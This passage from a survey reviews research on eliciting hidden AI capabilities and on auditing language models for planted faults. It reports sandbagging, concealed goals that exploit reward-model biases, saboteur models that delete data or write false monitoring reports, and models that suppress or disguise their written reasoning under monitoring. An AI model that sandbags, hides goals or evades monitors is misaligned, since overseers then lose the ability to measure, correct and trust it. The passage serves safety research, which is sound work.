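| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

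The largest gap within one model was 28 percentage points, for Opus 4.7. This contradicted Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, since Opus was the most capable of the three Claude models.

Starace reports that an error in how Anthropic's service and the software exchanged data spoiled 314 runs, all with the two planning scaffolds. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points. Leaving them out may exaggerate the gap, because the error tended to arise after the software had dropped earlier web links from the model's context, which probably happened more often on long, difficult questions.

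The other problem is that ReAct had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effects of structure and tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and switching between them changed Opus's score by less than two points and Haiku's by 26. On this fairer comparison, the weakest model was by far the most sensitive, as Starace had predicted, so the prediction may have failed more because of the tools than the structure.

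An evaluator who had used only the default ReAct set-up would still have badly underestimated Opus. Starace recommends trying at least one other scaffold before trusting a score. The paper also cites earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62% with more. METR's smaller differences are consistent with these findings, since extra effort probably helps less once a scaffold is good.

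### Agents that stop early or miss the obvious

Agents can also do badly because they give up too soon. In one set of optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems from a limited number of scores. Its final scores roughly doubled when the prompt included strategy advice and a hint that near-perfect results were possible, with a fresh agent taking over whenever one tried to finish. For GPT-5.5, the hint alone tripled the score. The hint was true, but someone using an agent on a new problem wouldn't know whether near-perfect results were possible. Simply requiring agents to use 95% of their budget before finishing backfired, as they wasted much of it retesting old attempts.

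Hexo AI's *Socrates* tested whether questions could bring out knowledge that an agent had but wasn't using. A Claude Haiku agent worked on five data science competitions, and before each experiment it had to satisfy an adviser that could only ask questions. In a task about detecting contact between American football players, the unaided agent tuned a threshold on its validation data, so it scored well there but far worse on the final test. When the adviser asked who had chosen the threshold and how, the agent corrected the mistake.

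The average improvement over the agent working alone was 55.9%, but most of this came from a 195.4% gain on the football task. Hexo AI ran a control in which a second agent offered only encouragement, such as "please continue to iterate and improve". On the football task, the agent scored 0.198 alone, 0.537 with encouragement and 0.584 with questions. Across the five tasks, scores were on average only about 3.6% higher with questions than with encouragement. When Hexo AI ran the unaided agent ten times on one task, the standard deviation was 15.5% of the mean score, so the advantage of questions over encouragement could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence for giving an agent some kind of reviewer than for having the reviewer ask questions.

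### Old models in new papers

Researchers also often test models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. It compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points and growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

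The researchers had to estimate most of the testing dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who report dates may be more careful to test recent models, so the typical gap probably lies between the two figures.

This audit mostly measures the choice of model, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests to check whether a newer model would change the conclusions. They did find serious gaps in how studies report elicitation. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on, and about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader who sees that "AI" failed at a task often can't tell which model was tested or how much effort went into getting it to succeed.

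### Abilities behind a password

A model that underperforms on purpose is harder to measure. To test whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose real ability they knew. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

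Further training worked very well if good demonstrations were available. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one locked subject could unlock others, even ones with a different password, but training on a subject that had never been locked did little.

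Poor demonstrations, however many there were, left performance below the model's real ability. When the researchers could grade answers but had no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked, as long as the locked model sometimes succeeded on its own. In mathematics, one locked model imitated such a weak model that it produced too few correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

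These experiments can't show how well prompting alone would work, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that resist it. Later work suggests that prompting alone sometimes helps. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), writing the beginning of the model's answer for it partly recovers a locked ability without any training.

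Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also try to elicit abilities by changing its internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this recovered as much multiple-choice reasoning ability from eleven password-locked models as further training did. The method recovered nothing from models locked with circuit breaking, a stronger lock that alters a model's internal representations as well as its answers.

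### Looking for sandbaggers

Real evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recreated this problem at the AI Security Institute with two other organisations. A red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3, two of which sandbagged on some tests. It also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

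The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one real sandbagger. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. Prompting was unreliable, and sandbaggers were especially hard to catch if they had learned to copy the answers of a model that was actually weaker. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models, but it still got only two of the five right.

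Training on one correct demonstration from the test in question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Someone who only wants to measure capability doesn't need that proof, because the score after training is the better estimate either way. Training on tasks where the models had not been sandbagging didn't help, which fits Greenblatt and colleagues' result for subjects that had never been locked.

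All these models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be harder to elicit from a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Their game also involved only one blue team.

### When elicitation can bound risk

To argue that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound on the harm it could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the assumptions needed to derive that bound from capability tests.

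If the worry is how people might misuse the model, the red team has to be more capable than the people it represents. For example, 100 full-time contractors might be more capable than a lone terrorist. The developer must also repeat the test as methods improve, but this is useful only if the developer can still restrict access to the model.

It is harder to rule out that the model itself will do something in real use that it didn't do in the test. A developer could start with a helpful-only model, which has been trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. To rely on prompting alone, the developer must list the plausible reasons for underperformance, argue that the training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. The training would probably expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might not do the same for sandbagging on a few crucial tests.

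Redwood Research thought that the models of its time could not sandbag in such a targeted way. That is less reassuring now, because Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can behave differently when they are being evaluated and can imitate the performance of weaker systems.

If the developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can train the model on the dangerous task itself. This gives a bound only if three assumptions hold:

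- A model that sandbags on the test tasks also sandbags on the training tasks. Suppose there are ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags only on the one about colluding with other AIs. If that task is in the test set, the training never touches the problem.
- Training penalises underperformance. It can't do so reliably if people are unable to recognise or demonstrate the best the model can do. An agent's best strategy may also be one that no person would use.
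- The penalty removes the underperformance. A model might avoid trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, so that training never rewards them. The locked model that produced too few correct answers in mathematics had a similar problem without any strategy behind it.

The password experiments mainly support the last assumption. They are weaker evidence for the others, because the researchers chose tasks with available correct answers and usually trained on problems like the locked ones. The argument is therefore weakest for models that are more capable than the people testing them. Redwood Research recommends trying elicitation on several kinds of artificial sandbagger, but a model might have abilities that researchers can't bring out even once, which they would need to do to build such a test.

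### What the EU Code asks for

Elicitation is also becoming part of regulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The aim is to measure the full range that the model can likely attain.

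According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computing at test time.

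The Code defines the state of the art as going "beyond best practice", which is a demanding standard in a field where METR described its own guidelines as guesses. The definition also includes propensities, which is awkward because a tendency that testers bring out under pressure may be rare in ordinary use.

The European Commission defines internal validity as the accuracy of a result within the test itself. Developers may show it with large enough samples, statistical power calculations, close reading of transcripts, and repeated tests under different conditions, including prompts of different strength. A single score from one scaffold would be poor evidence by these standards.

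These examples suggest that the Code's qualified evaluation teams need people who can design an experiment, keep test questions out of the training data and stop graders' expectations from affecting their marks, as well as people who can write a good prompt. To count as independent under the Code, an outside evaluator must also have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

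## Audits of models with planted faults

A qualified, independent evaluation team can still miss a fault it didn't think to look for. Nobody can count such misses in an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its faults. Researchers can count them if they plant the fault themselves, as the AI Security Institute's red team did in its sandbagging game. In other games, the fault is a hidden goal or habit that the investigators must identify. If the researchers include some harmless models, they can also count false alarms.

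### Anthropic's hidden-goal game

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to systematically exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human judges, and to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model might, for example, favour answers that end with a film recommendation.

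Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, following the same three stages:

1. Teach the model about the biases. It trains on artificial documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, including a liking for unnecessary decimal places.
2. Train it to exploit them. The original used example responses and reinforcement learning. The replication used pairs of responses and trained the model to prefer the one that exploited more biases. Five biases never came up at this stage, but the model came to exploit them more as well, so it had learned more than a list of habits.
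3. Train it to conceal the goal. A program questions the model in many ways, and the model learns to prefer responses that give nothing away.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model and three found its hidden goal. Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and inspect its internal activity. The data search and internal inspection were key to winning.

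Asking the model about its goal was much less useful. When an automated questioner pressed the rebuilt model after the third stage, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Less direct methods worked better on the original model. Having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. These rates are high enough to be useful to someone who can draw hundreds of samples and recognise a hint. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model.

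The habits remained visible. In one conversation, the rebuilt model mentioned that July has "31.0 days" and then denied having any hidden agenda. A good questioner could collect oddities like this, but would still need to work out what connected them. The training data contained documents describing the biases, which made that step easier. Developers looking for a fault that arose by accident can't count on finding such documents, so the game probably exaggerates how much a data search would help them.

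### Automated investigators

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. AI agents can repeat a game as often as researchers like without remembering earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents.

The first agent, which investigates a model freely, played the hidden-goal game. On its own it won 13% of the time, and it often failed because it got stuck on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone who didn't know the answer would still have to recognise which attempt was right. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent,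 so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

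Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) made this kind of automated search publicly available. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction describing a situation to test, such as a hospital system that discovers its managers are monitoring it. An auditor model then plays the users, invents the files and tools, and adapts to what the target model does. It can also rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 default measures, including user deception and self-preservation, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts.

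Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Some judges seemed slightly biased towards models from their own family. The scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, because many seeds set up extreme situations and others don't try to bring out the behaviour.

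Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions or badgered the target until it misbehaved, and Anthropic says the balance is still imperfect. Targets can also react to the story rather than the facts. Some tried to report their fictional employers for harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in candy. A worrying transcript therefore needs a follow-up, such as rerunning the scene with one detail changed.

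Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models recognising that they are being tested. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a collaboration with the AI Security Institute's red team, now includes more than 170 seeds.

### Detection rates on AuditBench

AuditBench uses 14 planted behaviours, because a single hidden goal can't show which auditing methods work in general. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, making 56 in total. Two of the four learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair then had weaker training against confessing, and the other had stronger training.

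The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each tool. These are some of the results across all 56 models:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
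| Text completion, with a helper model | Has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Writes the beginning of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without a helper | The investigator writes the inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
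| Petri transcripts | Supplies 50 transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper model made otherwise useless techniques useful by writing many varied inputs and returning all the responses. Without the helper, the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it could have. When the investigator used prefilling, it often supplied words the audited model would probably have written anyway. Skill at questioning matters in these audits, but a program that generates varied inputs can supply much of it.

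Tools for examining a model's internals did less well than the best prompting tools, though they sometimes provided an essential clue. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. With a tool that lists the concepts active inside the model, the investigator identified it in eight, because the list suggested looking at AI policy. With prefilling and a helper, the investigator identified it in 15.

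Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with stronger training against confessing. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, presumably because these models reproduce text from their training documents when they continue raw text. This lets auditors who don't have the training data do something like a search of it.

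AuditBench therefore doesn't support a general rule that access to a model's internals works better than questioning it. None of its 13 set-ups included the training data, so it can't show how much searching that data would have helped.

A newer tool, which trains models to describe their own habits, did slightly better. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. The lead may be smaller, since AuditBench's own figure for text completion is 58%. On the rebuilt reward-model exploiter, the tool revealed 16 of the 52 biases but never the goal behind them.

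### False alarms

AuditBench can't measure false alarms because all 56 models have a planted fault. Its success rates are also generous, because an investigator gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong. A developer who received that report would have to look into all ten problems without knowing which one was real.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless models that had no such training. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who audits Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to judge the five models, and got all of them right.

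The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but its summaries of thousands of transcripts left the evidence out. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. People are often better at seeing that a single transcript matters, while automated testers can check far more material, so it makes sense to use both.

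This test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. In the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, where the models did hide it, the blue team wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The test here also included only two harmless models, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time. The auditor was only moderately confident about these two, giving each a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur. Both harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and one wrote a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI.

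Pressing a model to confess can also produce false alarms. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned a model with no planted fault and checked its answers against AuditBench's 14 behaviours. It "confessed" to 12 of them in at most 1.5% of answers, but the rate reached 16.5% for the other two, promoting itself and making users emotionally attached. When pushed to name a goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. In AuditBench, honesty steering also led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

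A tool that responds more strongly to models with a fault may still give weak evidence in a single case. Shenoy and colleagues' tool produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% from AuditBench models that didn't. A response from a sandbagging model is therefore about twice as likely to contain such a claim. If one model in ten sandbags, a single claim raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%.

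### Rare faults and the choice of questions

An investigator can recognise a fault only after the model displays it. Suppose the shop's refund assistant breaks its $100 limit in one conversation out of 200. If a fault appears with probability p in each independent conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the fault appears once in 200 conversations, a test of 100 conversations will reveal it only 39% of the time. The tester needs about 600 for a 95% chance of finding it. Even 600 clean conversations are only weak evidence against rarer faults. A test of that size has a 74% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 2,000 conversations, which would then affect about five of the shop's 10,000 customers every month.

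A skilled tester can do much better by choosing what to ask. Suppose the assistant breaks the limit only when customers say they work for the shop. Such customers start 2% of conversations, and the assistant gives in to a quarter of them, which again makes one conversation in 200. A tester who poses as an employee needs only 11 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Most hunches are wrong, but at 11 conversations each, the tester can try 54 of them before random sampling would take fewer conversations. If none of the hunches is right, the targeted tests may find nothing, so it is sensible to keep some random conversations as well.

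The assistant fails in 25% of the targeted tests, but only 2% of customers make that claim, so the reported rate of this failure in ordinary use should be about 0.5%.

In a similar case from AuditBench, the planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Investigators rarely found it through chat alone. When the helper had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed that clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

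Testers can also learn more from each question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each question is to produce a bad response, even if the first response was fine. If the probabilities for n questions are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad response is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few questions can account for most of this risk. If 999 questions each have a probability of 0.0001 and one has a probability of 0.5, the total risk is about 55%. Without that one question, it would be under 10%.

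Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a given behaviour across a set of questions grows predictably with the number of questions. They took the ten riskiest questions in a small test, fitted a line to their transformed probabilities, and extended it to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, and the tester must already know which behaviour to measure.

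Researchers have also trained models to write the questions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) started with a large collection of prompts and the target model's responses. They trained an investigator model to work backwards from a response to a prompt that could have produced it. They then rewarded the investigator for prompts that made the wanted response more likely. Finally, they penalised it for reusing approaches it had already found, because otherwise it tended to settle on tricks such as telling the target to repeat a sentence.

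The investigator got a small Llama model to support common misconceptions in 85% of cases, and to display patterns of behaviour described in a manual of mental disorders in 81%. Those figures count a case as a success if at least one of 25 prompts worked. If prompts succeeded independently, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would be enough to reach 85%. Some prompts also led the model towards the result. To get it to say that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as someone who had just been bitten. This shows that the model can be made to give that response, but most people would call the response fiction rather than an error.

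*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for faults nobody has named in advance. The program looks at questions a model got right and wrong, proposes a pattern behind the errors, and writes new questions to test it. It keeps the new questions that the model gets wrong and groups them into descriptions of weaknesses. It found hundreds of weaknesses, including a tendency in OpenAI's o3-mini to accept false statements that the prompt had repeated. Seeing the model's written reasoning helped the program write harder legal questions, but not better questions for exposing false beliefs.

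Nobody had planted these faults, which makes the findings more realistic but leaves no way to count what the program missed. The program also discards questions the model answers correctly, so its results can't show how common each weakness is. A tester would need a fresh random sample to measure that.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief training on one subject, which can leave clear traces in the model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But models often haven't been trained to hide their natural faults, so a few plain questions may expose them.

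Some models also show their planted faults less reliably than documented. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from larger Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. Still, an investigator may miss a fault partly because the model shows it only weakly.

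Planting a fault can damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) found published test models that had lost much of their ability to hold a normal conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a gentler method, keeping the same hidden rules. One tool for reading the model's internals improved most at revealing the rule where general ability recovered most. Damage can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model.

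They then planted three biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up from real data: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor examined 163 of the resulting models. It was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. When the auditor could use only prompts, its success correlated most strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for its answer. Wang and colleagues had trained only the final answers, so they had not taught the models to reveal or hide the bias.

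This is closer to a natural fault than a secret loyalty to Russia is, but the effects of damage were inconsistent. Models with the racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less of it if they were better at conversation. The detection rate for one set of planted faults is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for another, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several different ways.

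The most worrying natural fault would be a goal that a capable model hides only when it recognises an audit. Prasanna and colleagues report that no existing test model does this reliably. Researchers have trained models to deny their faults, but this is a simpler form of concealment, so audits have left the more worrying case largely untested, even those with the best detection rates.

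## How far a model's answers about itself can be trusted

Investigators in the auditing games usually learned little by asking a model about its faults. Asking still takes less effort than any other way to learn about a model, and some of the model's answers are much easier to check than others.

Suppose the shop's refund assistant pays $240 for a coat, over its $100 limit. The manager could ask it whether it sent the money, why, whether it suspected the customer was a tester, and whether it would do the same tomorrow. The manager can check the payment records to see whether it sent the money. No record shows why it paid or what it suspected, so checking those answers takes an experiment or a look at the model's internal activity. The manager can check what it would do tomorrow by giving it similar requests, as long as it treats test requests like real ones.

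### Answers about facts

Where no record exists, a tester can ask the same question many times in separate conversations. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers, while one that has the information tends to repeat it. The tester groups the answers by meaning, so that "Monday" and "the first day of the week" count as one answer, and measures how widely the meanings spread. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the spread, called semantic entropy, is:

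H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. If 18 give one date and two give another, H is about 0.47, and if they split evenly between five dates, it is 2.32. A high H is a good reason to distrust the answer. A low H is weaker evidence that the answer is true, because if the payment tool wrongly reported that the refund had gone through, the assistant would give the same false answer 20 times. H would also be 0 if the model told the same lie every time.

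Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, recommend questioning a model more like the way people question each other, by asking for justifications, changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and confronting the model with contradictions. They point out that people also invent plausible reasons for what they do, and that others cope by testing those reasons. But they warn that a system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive.

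Testers can also easily produce consistency by accident. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave language models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its value elsewhere, either one value at a time or all in one response. In a single response, each prediction depended on the ones before it, and the resulting curves were more coherent but fitted the original points less well. A tester who puts ten related questions in one message may get ten answers that agree mainly because the model wrote them together.

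The wording of the question also affected the predictions. A correct description of the type of curve improved them, and a wrong one made them worse. When Lei and Cooper warned the models that the points did not determine a single curve, the predictions requested separately spread out where the curve was less certain. The warning had much less effect when the models gave all the values together.

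The models' confidence fell and then recovered as they received more points of evidence, and the same points in a different order could lead to different final predictions. Lei and Cooper also ran a standard statistical method for comparison, and it ended in the same state whatever the order. They call the models' predictions "beliefs" but say they don't mean the model's internal state. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and they answered without written reasoning, so current models may be steadier. An interviewer should still vary the framing and order of the questions before treating an answer as the model's view.

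A model can also report on a conversation it has just had, and Anthropic uses such reports to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses that asks it to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

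If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, though, only about 7% of the flags would be correct at those rates, so a person or another system would still have to review them. The figures also measure agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. The question is mostly about what the user wanted, and a model that accurately reports a user's misconduct may be less likely to disclose its own.

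### Stated reasons

If a tester asks the assistant why it paid $240, it will give a fluent explanation, perhaps that the customer had been loyal for years. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning, so testers can read it without asking. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so they mostly look for cases where the explanation must have left something out.

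Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the remark probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues showed that models can instead write a step-by-step justification for an answer they took from a superficial cue.

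The results of such a test need to be corrected for answers that switch by chance. Suppose 30 answers out of 100 switch to the hinted option, and ten of the explanations for those switches mention the hint. The uncorrected disclosure rate is ten out of 30, or a third. If five of the 30 answers would have switched on a rerun without the hint, the hint caused only 25 switches, and the corrected rate is ten out of 25, or 40%.

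Researchers can also tamper with the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues cut it short or inserted mistakes, and found that models could still reach the right answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended entirely on the text. That doesn't make the text false, because a model might solve an easy problem without written steps and still describe a valid method.

Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them on standard benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it may say yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, say yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, and support each answer with a different, plausible argument. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

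*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment that found a substantial advantage for three reasoning models over their non-reasoning counterparts, but the experiment used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. The paper also describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. A tester may find an omission harder to spot than a false statement, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

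Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an example from Claude Opus 4.6 in which a user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line. When the line was included, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Someone who saw only the exchange might think the model had been careless.

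A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals ability that its final answers hide. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. Comparing a model's reasoning with what it does can therefore expose sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

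That condition is becoming less safe to assume. In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities published a test of whether models could alter their written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports success rates between 0.1% and 15.4% across 13 models. These low rates were reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a rate of 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra on reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% and 1.7% for two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking.

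A model that changes its written reasoning when told to won't necessarily disguise it unprompted. But when OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote much less of it, and in some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings it wrote none. Yet Astra showed about half as many serious signs of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, so a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, including informative written reasoning, are weakening.

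### Reports of internal states

When a model says it feels uneasy or suspects a trick, it may just be continuing the conversation as a person would, since its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether such reports can be more than that by planting something inside a model and asking whether it noticed.

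Lindsey sets four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must also depend on the state, so that a different state would produce a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because it was trained to say so fails this second condition, although the statement is true. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written and can read back. Finally, the model must have registered the state in some way before putting it into words. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

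The main experiment went like this:

1. Record the model's internal activity just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
3. In some trials, add the numbers for a word to the model's activity while it responds. In others, add nothing.
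4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before naming the word, and then names it correctly.

Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought matters because the injection alone could make the model more likely to say "bread". Answering yes requires some further step.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it agreeable. Lindsey also invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention the word, and it still detected the injection 18% of the time.

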